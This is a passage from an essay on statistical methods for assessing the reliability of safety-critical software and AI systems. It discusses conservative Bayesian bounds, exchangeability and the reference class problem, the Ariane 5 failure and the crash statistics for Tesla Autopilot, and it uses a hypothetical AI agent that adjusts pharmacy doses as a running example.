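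Zhao and colleagues then drop the assumption that π is known and let imperfect systems have any mix of failure rates. The assessor now also needs a belief about R, the share of systems that are imperfect but would still pass all n tests. With one statement about θ and one about R, seeing ten systems with clean records makes the assessor more doubtful, in one case raising the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the worst prior includes a process that makes slightly too few perfect systems but no unreliable ones, and a run of clean records makes that process more probable relative to the others.

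The assessor has to supply seven numbers to make progress, including an absolute upper limit on R. Zhao and colleagues imagine a nuclear operator and its regulator negotiating over them. When the two nearly agree on the limit, fifty clean systems reduce the operator's doubt from 5% to 0.05% and the regulator's from 10% to 0.12%. If the operator sets the limit at 0.91% and the regulator at 9.8%, the operator's doubt still falls to 0.05%, but the regulator's rises to 11%. By negotiating, they at least learn that the limit is the number to argue about.

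### The risk in early operation

Safety arguments often end in one claim and a degree of confidence in it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how people seem to have reasoned at one stage about the main protection software at Sizewell B. People were reasonably confident that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. To be safe, they would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain.

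Conservative inference can check this. If the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and says nothing more, the worst prior has a rate of exactly y with probability 1 − x and a rate of 1 with probability x. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x)y + x

For this to be at most one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, the assessor needs to be about 99.91% confident in the original claim.

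It is very pessimistic to assume that a system fails every time if its safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor set a lower limit for that case. If p_L is the probability that the claimed rate q_L is correct, and q_H is the highest rate that the assessor considers possible if it isn't, the probability of an accident on the next demand is at most

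p_L·q_L + (1 − p_L)·q_H

Suppose the claimed rate is one in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The bound is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so halving that doubt would roughly halve the bound, while lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would barely change it.

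The doubt is reasonable even after a careful assessment. Bishop and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, where such assessments were badly wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, they add that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start. They suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much.

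The bound also applies to the pharmacy's first year. Suppose the developer claims a 2% risk of a serious incident and is 80% confident in this figure, but accepts that the risk could be 50% if it has misunderstood something. The bound is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, which exceeds the hospital's 10% limit. Lowering the claim to 1% reduces the bound only to 10.8%, while keeping the 2% claim and raising the confidence to 90% reduces it to 6.8%.

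A second safeguard would also lower the bound. Suppose the hospital limits how many records the agent can change in an hour, and the developer is 75% confident that this limit would keep the risk to 10% even if the developer's main claim is wrong. The bound then falls to 5.6%. Bishop and colleagues recommend arguments with fallback claims of this kind.

The early-operation bound averages over the case where the claim is right and the case where it is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a more cautious rule for individual actions of an AI system. Several hypotheses about the world may fit the data but disagree about whether an action is harmful. If one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, and another has a posterior probability of 5% and predicts a 30% chance, the average predicted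 chance of harm is only 1.6%.

Bengio and colleagues instead look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic. They derive conditions under which the probability of harm under this hypothesis is an upper bound on the probability under the unknown true hypothesis. In the example, the bound would be 30% if a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 5% counts as plausible. The true hypothesis has to be among those considered, so the bound does not protect against a danger that nobody has thought of.

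### Building a record by starting small

The early-operation bound improves as the system runs without failures in its new setting. Each demand without a failure makes very high failure rates less believable, so the assessor can stop assuming the original q_H. After N such demands, the most worrying failure rate is roughly one in N, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure already and a much lower one would do less harm.

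Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000. It takes about 1,000 clean demands to bring the expected rate down to one in 10,000. The same calculation gives these figures for other numbers of demands, if the rate could initially be as high as 1:

| Clean demands in the new setting | Highest expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.085% |
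| 1,000 | 0.0095% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018% |
| 100,000 | 0.0011% |

The bound falls by far the most over the first hundred demands. After that, it falls more and more slowly towards the claimed rate of 0.001%, which it never reaches. The pharmacy could therefore begin with a few hundred dose changes and have a pharmacist check each one before it takes effect. The developer would count the agent's errors before the pharmacist corrected them, so it could collect evidence about the agent with less risk to patients.

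In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop and colleagues work out how quickly an operator can expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles after starting small. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a given amount of future operation without a mishap. The assessor states only a prior probability that the vehicles will never cause a mishap through a design fault. The worst-case probability of mishap-free operation then depends only on this prior and on the ratio of future to past operation.

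The table shows how far ahead the assessor can be 95% confident of no mishaps. A horizon of 5 means five times as long as the fleet has already run.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Horizon for a constant fleet | Horizon for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With a prior of 92% and a constant fleet, two months without a mishap are enough for confidence in the next ten. The most dangerous possibility is a fleet that averages one mishap in about 2.7 times the operation so far. Such a fleet could easily have had no mishaps in the first two months but would probably have one in the next ten.

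When a fleet is growing, a clean record supports confidence over a shorter period because more vehicles are on the road each month. If production is constant, a clean year supports confidence in about another year and a half. If the company suddenly doubles production after five clean years, the period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8 and then starts to recover. A developer that adds customers faster than its record grows could lose confidence in the same way, even if nothing has gone wrong.

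The prior matters at least as much as the record. If an assessor gives the vehicles only a 50% chance of having no dangerous faults, the horizon is one fifth of the past operation, so ten clean months support only two more. Bishop and colleagues think high confidence is plausible for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a simple safety monitor can stop the vehicle, but much less plausible for cars on public roads. The pharmacy could have a small program that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers might be able to verify it thoroughly, but it would not catch a wrong dose below the maximum.

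For more complex systems, the assessor can replace the claim of "no dangerous faults" with a claim of a very low failure rate. The results are nearly the same if the future period is short enough for that rate to add almost no risk.

The method also requires the system and its use to stay the same, unless the developer can show that a change does not reduce safety. A single mishap invalidates the argument, because the prior confidence was that the vehicles would never have one. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, when a mishap would be alarming for a system meant to have very few.

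### Moving to a second city

The developer wants its record elsewhere to count in the new setting. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much it should count, again for self-driving vehicles.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues add a prior belief that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident of this before the road tests needs only 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Their conservative Bayesian method can therefore require less testing than RAND's frequentist one,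 or considerably more, depending on the assessor's prior confidence.

Suppose the vehicles have driven those 69 million clean miles in city A, and the company wants to make the same claim in city B. It must state how confident it is that their fatality rate is no higher there than in city A.

| Confidence that city B is no worse | Clean miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
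| 80% | 170 million |

This replaces the vague question of whether two settings are "similar" with a number that people can dispute. It also shows how much a small doubt matters, since a 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required, over a quarter of what the company had to drive in city A.

At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles in city B than it needed in city A, even though it thinks city B is probably no worse. This is because it began in city A with 90% confidence in a very low fatality rate, but for city B it has stated only how the two cities compare. If it could defend the original belief for city B directly, 69 million miles would be enough there too.

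If the company is 80% confident that city B is no worse than city A, a very long clean record in city A can even increase the number of miles needed in city B. That leaves a 20% chance that city B is worse, and the worst prior combines a dangerous city B with an almost perfectly safe city A. A long clean record in city A makes this combination more probable.

The formula gives more manageable numbers for the pharmacy. Suppose the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the agent makes at most one wrong dose change in 1,000, and was 90% confident at the start in a rate of one in 100,000. The developer needs about 755 error-free dose changes at a first hospital. It then needs about 200 more at the pharmacy if it is 99% confident that the agent does no worse there, or about 1,900 if it is 80% confident. A pharmacy might well be able to check that many changes during a trial.

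### When a clean record is too good

All these calculations assume that demands succeed or fail independently of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model uses the probability that the system fails on a demand and the probability that it fails again straight after a failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes.

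In the most extreme case, every demand has the same outcome as the first. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many there are, so tests after the first add no evidence.

Salako and Zhao consider assessors who give a 5% probability to the tests clustering in this way. At first, clean tests raise their confidence almost as much as if they had assumed independence. As more clean tests come in, their worst-case confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Any probability of clustering, however small, eventually has this effect. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that failures and successes alternate more than they would by chance, makes no noticeable difference.

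A simple example shows why. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the agent fails independently on one request in 100,000, and a 5% chance that it has a 1% failure rate but that all the tests share one outcome. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of the second possibility is still about 5%. After 100,000, it is 12%, because an agent of the first kind would probably have failed at least once by then. After 500,000, it is 89%. The record has become too good for an honest failure rate of one in 100,000. (If the assessor also allowed for agents that fail much less often, the doubt would grow more slowly.)

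Salako and Zhao suggest several innocent-looking causes of such a record. The tests may be too easy, or the people or programs checking the results may be missing failures. At the pharmacy, the developer can check for missed failures by inserting a few deliberate errors and seeing whether anyone reports them. Preliminary results also suggest that the doubt weakens the assessor's conclusion much less if the assessor gives some prior probability to the system having no faults.

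### Arbitrary priors and weak claims

The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that priors are arbitrary. This matters most when failures are too rare for the record to outweigh the prior. If the assessor chooses a prior distribution for mathematical convenience, its exact shape can determine the result, even though nobody believes the details.

Conservative inference is a good reply to this form of the objection. The assessor doesn't have to choose a curve, and nobody can object that a more pessimistic curve would also have fitted the stated beliefs. The stated beliefs are still open to challenge, as they should be. A hospital can ask why the developer is 80% confident and reject the figure.

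An argument can use a cautious prior and still be too optimistic. In a hierarchical model, the calculation assumes the worst about the distribution of failure rates but still assumes that the new system's failure rate comes from that distribution. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a confidence bound gives too optimistic an expected failure rate, and vice versa. An assessor who works out the worst case for one claim and reuses it for another may therefore be too optimistic without realizing it.

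Assuming the worst prior makes the claims weak. For the assessor who is 80% confident in a failure rate of one in 100,000 and sees 1,000 clean demands, the worst prior gives an expected rate of 0.0095%. If the remaining 20% were spread evenly over all rates between 0 and 1, the expected rate would be about 0.001%, nine times lower. But the assessor would have to justify the even spread, and there is no good reason for it.

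A company's stated beliefs also limit what it can claim from any record. If it states only its confidence that the fatality rate is below a certain target, no number of fatality-free miles will support a claim that the rate is below a lower target. Accidents also increase the number of miles needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, after 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below that of human drivers, whereas a uniform prior requires about 6.4 billion.

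Zhao and colleagues admitted in 2018 that such results may disappoint people seeking permission to operate a system, and they saw no way to avoid this. The assessor can always get a stronger claim by stating another belief, as with the second percentile in their simplest example, but somebody has to be able to defend that belief.

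## Whether counting frequencies avoids the need for a prior

Frequentists want to avoid defending a belief about the failure rate. A regulator can check the developer's count of 2 incidents in 40 organisations by contacting the organisations, but it has nothing to check a prior against. The developer also has an interest in choosing an optimistic prior. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of an incident at the next organisation is 7%. If the developer instead treats its engineering experience as equivalent to 200 organisations with one incident among them, the estimate falls to (1 + 2) / (200 + 40), or 1.25%.

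Bayesians reply that frequentists also rely on a judgement, because someone must decide that the pharmacy belongs with the 40 organisations. Savage (1962), a leading Bayesian statistician, thought the role of subjective probability was, in a sense, "to make statistics less subjective". If counting requires a judgement anyway, stating that judgement allows the hospital to challenge it.

### False claims among the systems that pass

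A confidence method is attractive mainly because it limits how often it leads to false claims, whatever the true failure rates are. Suppose the developers of 1,000 systems each run 3,000 test demands, and claim a failure rate below 0.1% if their system passes them all. A system with a true rate of 0.1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing. So even if every system has a rate that high, on average fewer than 50 of the 1,000 will get a false claim, and calculating this limit doesn't require a prior.

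But a hospital only sees the systems that passed. Suppose some of the 1,000 systems never fail and the others fail on 0.12% of demands, slightly more than the claim allows:

| Systems that never fail | Systems that fail 0.12% of the time | Expected number that pass | Share of passing systems with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 125 | 20% |
| 10 | 990 | 37 | 73% |

The method's error guarantee holds in both rows, since only about 25 or 27 systems in 1,000 receive false claims. But the hospital can't tell whether to expect 20% or 73% of the claims it reads to be false unless it knows how common good systems were before the tests, which is the kind of information a prior contains.

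Frequentists can answer that regulators should make developers register every test in advance. If a regulator saw 37 passes in 1,000 tests, it would know that this many could easily have passed even if every system were bad. This is a good reason to have a register, but the regulator would then be judging one system by the results of others, and would have to decide which others to count.

### De Finetti's theorem

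The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the Bayesian reply exact in the 1930s. Write a 1 for each organisation that has a serious incident in its first year and a 0 for each one that doesn't. Someone judges the organisations exchangeable if they give every reordering of a pattern of results the same probability. In notation close to that of McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), a set of lecture notes, this means that for every permutation σ of the labels,

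Pr(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ) = Pr(Y₁ = y_σ(1), …, Yₙ = y_σ(n))

Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Modelling*, give the example of someone who repeatedly tosses a drawing pin under the same conditions. Most observers would think the order of the tosses makes no difference, even if they disagree about how often the pin will land point up.

There are 780 ways to choose which two of the 40 organisations have an incident. Someone who judges the organisations exchangeable must think all 780 equally likely before seeing the results. But someone who knows that only ten of the organisations let the agent change records is unlikely to think this.

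De Finetti proved that if a person is willing to extend this judgement to any number of further cases, there is a probability distribution Q such that

Pr(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(θ)

where k is the number of incidents among the n organisations. The expression inside the integral is the probability of the pattern if each organisation independently has an incident with probability θ. The integral averages this over the possible values of θ, weighted by Q. The person therefore has the same beliefs as someone who thinks that there is a single unknown rate θ and has a prior Q for it. Q describes their beliefs about the share of organisations that would have an incident in the very long run. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, calls such beliefs mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments.

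The blog post *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem* expresses doubt that the theorem offers much to people who already accept Bayesian methods. That may be right, but the theorem is more useful for answering a developer that claims not to have a prior. If the developer treats the pharmacy and the 40 organisations as interchangeable and gives coherent probabilities to their results, it has a prior even if it hasn't written one down. The developer can avoid this by taking a strict frequentist position and refusing, as von Mises would, to give the pharmacy's result a probability, but then it can't say that the pharmacy has a 5% chance of an incident.

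We can sometimes work out what an unstated prior must look like. Suppose the developer always uses the observed frequency as the probability of an incident at the next organisation. After seeing only its first customer, the developer would have to be certain that the second would have the same result, whether that was an incident or a clean year. This makes sense only for someone who was almost sure from the start that either nearly every organisation would have an incident or nearly none would. With 40 organisations, the effect is small, since the developer gets 5% instead of the 7% from a uniform prior. With the eight healthcare organisations, the developer gets a risk of exactly zero.

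The condition about further cases also matters. Suppose we know that exactly one of three organisations will have an incident, but not which one. The three are exchangeable, yet clean years at the first two would make an incident at the third certain. Bernardo and Smith use an example with the same structure to show that some exchangeable judgements can't extend even to a fourth case. With four organisations, every group of three would have to contain exactly one incident, which is impossible. When the judgement extends indefinitely, a clean year at one organisation never makes an incident at another more likely, and the developer's argument relies on this.

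### A number for "no relevant difference"

It is often unreasonable to judge all the cases exchangeable. Suppose the person with the drawing pin uses a metal pin for the odd tosses and a plastic-coated one for the even tosses. Bernardo and Smith point out that many people would still judge the odd tosses exchangeable with one another, and likewise the even tosses, but not the whole sequence. This is called partial exchangeability. In a drug trial, people might judge patients exchangeable only within each combination of dose, sex and age group.

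Suppose the two groups are the developer's earlier customers and hospital pharmacies. There are now two unknown rates, θ₁ and θ₂, and one joint prior for both:

Pr(results) = ∫∫ θ₁^k₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁ − k₁) θ₂^k₂ (1 − θ₂)^(n₂ − k₂) dQ(θ₁, θ₂)

For this formula to hold, someone who knows the total number of incidents in one group must also think that the other group's results give no further information about which members of the first group had incidents.

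How much we can learn about pharmacies from the earlier customers depends on how the joint prior connects the two rates. If the prior treats the rates as independent, even 40,000 earlier customers provide no information about pharmacies. If it treats them as certain to be equal, each earlier customer counts as much as a pharmacy would. Bernardo and Smith also describe an intermediate prior, which gives the two rates a probability π of being equal and spreads the remaining probability over unequal pairs.

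Here π is the confidence that there is no relevant difference between pharmacies and the earlier customers, the third premise of the developer's argument. The table shows how π affects the chance of an incident at the first pharmacy. The table uses a uniform prior for the earlier customers' rate and, if pharmacies differ, a separate uniform prior for the pharmacies' rate.

| Probability that the rates are equal | After 2 incidents in 40 organisations | After 40 incidents in 4,000 organisations |
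|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 25.5% |

To meet the hospital's 10% limit with the record of 40 organisations, the developer has to be at least 93% confident that the rates are equal. (If it expected a pharmacy rate of 20% instead of 50% when the rates differ, 78% would be enough.) The record can't change this confidence, π, even if it grows to 4,000 organisations, because the earlier results are equally probable whether or not pharmacies are different.

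This also allows a reading of the third premise between the weak and strong ones, because a developer that has searched more thoroughly for differences can defend a higher π.

### Choosing deployments by lottery

Frequentists can reply that nobody has to judge the organisations similar if they are chosen at random. Suppose a regulator has a list of 2,000 hospital pharmacies, picks 40 by lottery and has them use the agent for a year. Every set of 40 has the same chance of selection, which is a physical fact about the lottery that anyone can check. If none of the 40 has an incident, the regulator can state with 95% confidence that at most about 7% of the 2,000 would have had one, however much the pharmacies differ.

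Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as a step from a population or sample to a new individual. They think either de Finetti's exchangeability or the statistician Ronald Fisher's concept of a subpopulation can connect the two. The lottery helps on both approaches, because a Bayesian who knows nothing else about the pharmacies has good reason to judge the 40 exchangeable with the rest.

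The two sides start to disagree once the regulator sees which pharmacies it has drawn. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 would give the agent write access. The lottery has about a 1.4% chance of picking none of them. The frequentist guarantee already accounts for such draws, because it is an average over all possible draws. But a regulator that can see it has drawn only read-only pharmacies would be unwise to apply the 7% bound to one that wants write access.

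Deployments are rarely chosen by lottery. Software companies sometimes release a new version to a random share of their users first, and auditors can draw requests at random from a log, but these samples come from settings where the software already runs. A lottery supports a claim about the developer's pharmacy only if that pharmacy could have been drawn. Nobody chose the 40 organisations by such a lottery, so the developer has to rely on judgement to connect them to the pharmacy.

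### Hájek's argument against the Bayesian

Hájek argued in 2007 that Bayesians have the reference class problem too. A radical subjectivist such as de Finetti requires only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Devanesan imagines someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. Whatever the evidence, this is coherent as long as the person also gives a 1% chance to its not exploding. Similarly, the developer could coherently assign a one-in-a-million chance to an incident in the pharmacy without choosing a reference class, but the hospital would have no reason to act on that number. Hájek calls accounts like de Finetti's "no-theory" theories of probability because they leave it unclear why probability should guide our decisions.

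Most Bayesians therefore want to connect belief to something in the world. One way is the Principle of Direct Probability, under which someone who knows the frequency of incidents in a class should use it as the probability of an incident for a member of that class. But the pharmacy belongs to several classes with different frequencies, so someone has to choose which class to use.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different rule in 1980, the Principal Principle, which ties belief to objective chance. Let C be a reasonable person's degree of belief before they have any evidence, X the proposition that A has chance x, and E any other admissible evidence. Then

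C(A | X and E) = x

Roughly, evidence is admissible if it affects belief in a proposition A only by affecting belief about A's chance. For example, a coin's weight is admissible evidence about how the coin landed, but a reliable report of the result is not.

The Principal Principle doesn't involve reference classes, because the chance belongs to the individual case. But the hospital still has to find out the chance, which on Lewis's account would take the complete history of the world up to that time and a complete theory of chance. Devanesan regards this as impractical and mentions an alternative by Helen Beebee and David Papineau, in which people should match their beliefs to the probability relative to what they know about the situation. This works well for someone who knows only one relevant frequency, but the hospital knows several.

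Devanesan compares this to a patient who takes two drugs when doctors know only what each drug does on its own. Together, the drugs might help more, cancel each other out or do harm. He concludes that no degree of belief about their combined effect is rational without some evidence of how they interact. A Bayesian could disagree, since a prior always provides a number, but when the only evidence is one healthcare organisation with write access, that number comes mostly from the prior. The Bayesian then has to justify the choice of prior instead of the choice of class.

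Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that the pharmacy seems to have several probabilities of an incident when it should have only one. He dissolves this problem by treating conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define the probability of A given B in terms of unconditional probabilities, as P(A and B) / P(B). On his view, the probability of an incident given write access and the probability given healthcare are different quantities, so they can have different values without contradiction, just as a town can be close to one city and far from another.

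The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities the hospital should use to decide whether to install the agent. Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

Later work offers some help with this problem. Devanesan points to methods that derive a probability for the individual case from a causal model, including one by Michael Strevens and another by Wallmann and Williamson. Mauricio Suárez gives each set of conditions that can generate an outcome its own probability function, so the conditions are part of the probability from the start. For the pharmacy, this again means estimating each step by which a wrong change reaches a patient, and the frequency for each step still comes from some reference class. Multicalibration doesn't solve the problem either, because it works only for large numbers of predictions.

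Hájek's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that becoming a Bayesian solves the problem. But the two approaches may still differ in how easy it is to see the judgements behind them. If the developer writes that it is 90% confident that pharmacies have the same incident rate as its earlier customers, the hospital can ask why. If it writes only "2 of 40", the hospital may not notice that the developer has made a judgement. A Bayesian can hide the judgement just as well, though, by putting the pharmacy and the 40 organisations into one hierarchical model without comment.

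### Estimating the prior from the data

Empirical Bayes is a compromise in which the developer uses a hierarchical model but estimates the common distribution of failure rates from the record instead of stating a prior for it.

Suppose each of the 40 organisations sent 1,000 requests, and their minor error rates average 1%. Even if they all had the same true rate, chance would give the observed rates a variance of about 0.10 squared percentage points. If the observed variance is 0.36, then about 0.26 of it, or 72%, reflects real differences. An organisation with an observed rate of 3% is two points above the average, so the developer keeps 72% of that gap and estimates its true rate at about 2.4%. If the observed variance had been only 0.12, most of it would be due to chance and the estimate would be about 1.4%.

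The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a 1972 objection to such models by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who asked whether an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic when records showed that schools differed widely. Exchangeability allows schools to differ in quality, as long as the person making the judgement has no information about which ones are better. Kempthorne's objection was that such information was available. The developer also has information like this, since it knows which organisations gave write access.

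A pharmacy that hasn't started using the agent has no observed rate to adjust, so its empirical Bayes estimate is the average rate across the earlier organisations. In an untested setting, the method therefore gives much the same answer as counting, and it requires the same assumption that the pharmacy belongs in the same reference class as those organisations.

For serious incidents, the developer can't even estimate how much the organisations differ, because the same count could come from a small risk at every organisation or a large risk at a few. Adding more organisations wouldn't help, because each provides only one yes-or-no result for its first year. The developer would need results from several years at each organisation.

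### A record of past safety claims

The prior could also come from a record of how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much, as Bishop and colleagues propose. They suggest collecting data on an industry's history and on the trustworthiness of different assurance methods. If a regulator kept this record, the prior would no longer be the developer's opinion.

Suppose a regulator has files on 200 earlier claims, 6 of which turned out to be wrong. By the rule of succession, the next claim has a 7 in 202 chance of being wrong, or about 3.5%. Suppose also that the developer claims a 2% risk for the pharmacy, and that the risk could be 50% if that claim is wrong. The early-operation bound is then 3.7%, well within the hospital's 10% limit.

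But perhaps only 12 of the 200 claims were about AI systems in healthcare, and 2 of those were wrong. The chance that the next claim is wrong is now 3 in 14, or 21%, and the bound rises to 12.3%. The regulator must therefore choose a reference class, and in this example the hospital's decision depends on that choice. The developer might object that most of the 12 claims came from companies with less careful engineers, and the hospital might object that most of the 200 were about much simpler systems.

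Wrong claims are also hard to identify. Bishop and colleagues say that an accident, a near miss or a new analysis may reveal them, but when a claimed failure rate is very low, there may be no accident for years. Suppose a developer claims one failure in a million demands and the true rate is one in 100,000. The system would still have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 demands without a failure. If regulators counted only failures in use, about nine in ten claims that were wrong by this factor of ten would look correct at that point. Bishop and colleagues think that carefully demonstrated claims usually aren't very dangerously wrong, but the proposed data would have to test this impression.

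The record would still be useful when a company makes its first claim about hospital pharmacies, because the company has no relevant history of its own but regulators may have hundreds of claims from other companies. Regulators could also use the record to check confidence methods. If many more than 5% of the bounds calculated at 95% confidence turned out to be too low, some of the assumptions behind them would be wrong.

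### Two sentences for the pharmacy

Suppose the developer accepts the case for using the ten organisations that gave the agent write access, two of which had a serious incident. A frequentist would let the developer write: "If the pharmacy and these ten organisations are independent random draws from one population, then at most 51% of that population would have a serious incident in the first year, according to a method that sets this limit too low no more than 5% of the time." A Bayesian would let the developer write: "We judge the pharmacy exchangeable with these ten organisations and started from a uniform prior for their incident rate, so we believe it has a 25% chance of a serious incident in its first year."

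## How well past records have carried over to new settings

Both sentences about the pharmacy depend on a judgement that it resembles the earlier organisations. Engineers, drivers and regulators have made similar judgements when rockets and cars with a record in one setting moved to another, and we can compare those records with what happened next.

### Ariane 4's guidance system on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures how a rocket is pointing and moving. Engineers had taken the system's design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred. Anyone who relied on that record was using Ariane 4 flights as the reference class for Ariane 5.

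The software that failed was meant to align the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it also ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far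 that the rocket broke apart.

If Ariane 4 had made fifty flights without this failure, someone who treated all launches as the same kind of demand would have calculated an upper 95% bound of 5.8% on the probability of failure at the next launch. But every Ariane 5 flight would follow a new, faster path, which was an untested kind of demand, so the bound under Bishop and Povyakalo's method was 100%. Thousands more Ariane 4 flights would not have lowered it. The backup unit didn't help because it protected against random hardware faults, and this was a design error that both units shared.

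The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against flight path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification.

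The board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the failure, which none of the Ariane 4 flights had done. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole rocket, but it dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

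### Autopilot on freeways and on other roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. In 2018, Tesla began publishing the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot and for cars using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower. This difference doesn't by itself show that Autopilot would prevent 43% of crashes wherever people used it.

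Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested this by adjusting for road type. Tesla didn't publish crashes by road type, so he combined its figures with two studies of everyday driving. The first followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour made up 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot and 30% of the distance driven without it. The second study recorded 3,500 American drivers, who had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

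The adjustment is a form of importance weighting. If r is the crash rate with Autopilot on freeways, and the ratio of 2.01 also holds for Autopilot, then its overall rate is 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r, or about 1.07r. The drivers in the second study did 28% of their driving on freeways. With that mix, the rate would be 0.28r + 0.72 × 2.01r, or about 1.73r, which is 61% higher. The same calculation raises the rate without Autopilot by only about 1%. These are the averages over Goodall's eleven quarters:

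| Crashes per 100 million miles | With Autopilot | With active safety features only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% lower |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |

In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. Nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed drivers, and fewer than 1% were under 25, an age group whose crash rate is more than twice the average. Adjusting the ages of Tesla drivers to match those of the general public raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but it hardly affects the comparison between driving with and without Autopilot, because Goodall applied the same owners' ages to both.

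Adjusting for road type requires its own reference class, and the choice makes a large difference. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Goodall took his ratio of 2.01 from a much broader category that included any crash serious enough to report to the police. The study he used found 668 crashes per 100 million miles in that category, but only 27 with an airbag deployment. Tesla's rate without Autopilot, about 49, is much closer to the airbag figure. Airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways than off them, at 29 and 26 per 100 million miles. If Goodall had used the ratio of those two rates, Autopilot's advantage would have grown from 43% to about 47%.

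He had a good reason to avoid it, since the study covered only about 34 million miles and the airbag figures come from roughly nine crashes. But with so few crashes, neither 10% nor 47% is well established. Goodall also says that the crash definitions probably don't match perfectly and that he had to assume the ratio for other drivers applied to Teslas. His study makes a stronger case against carrying over the 43% than for any particular figure to replace it.

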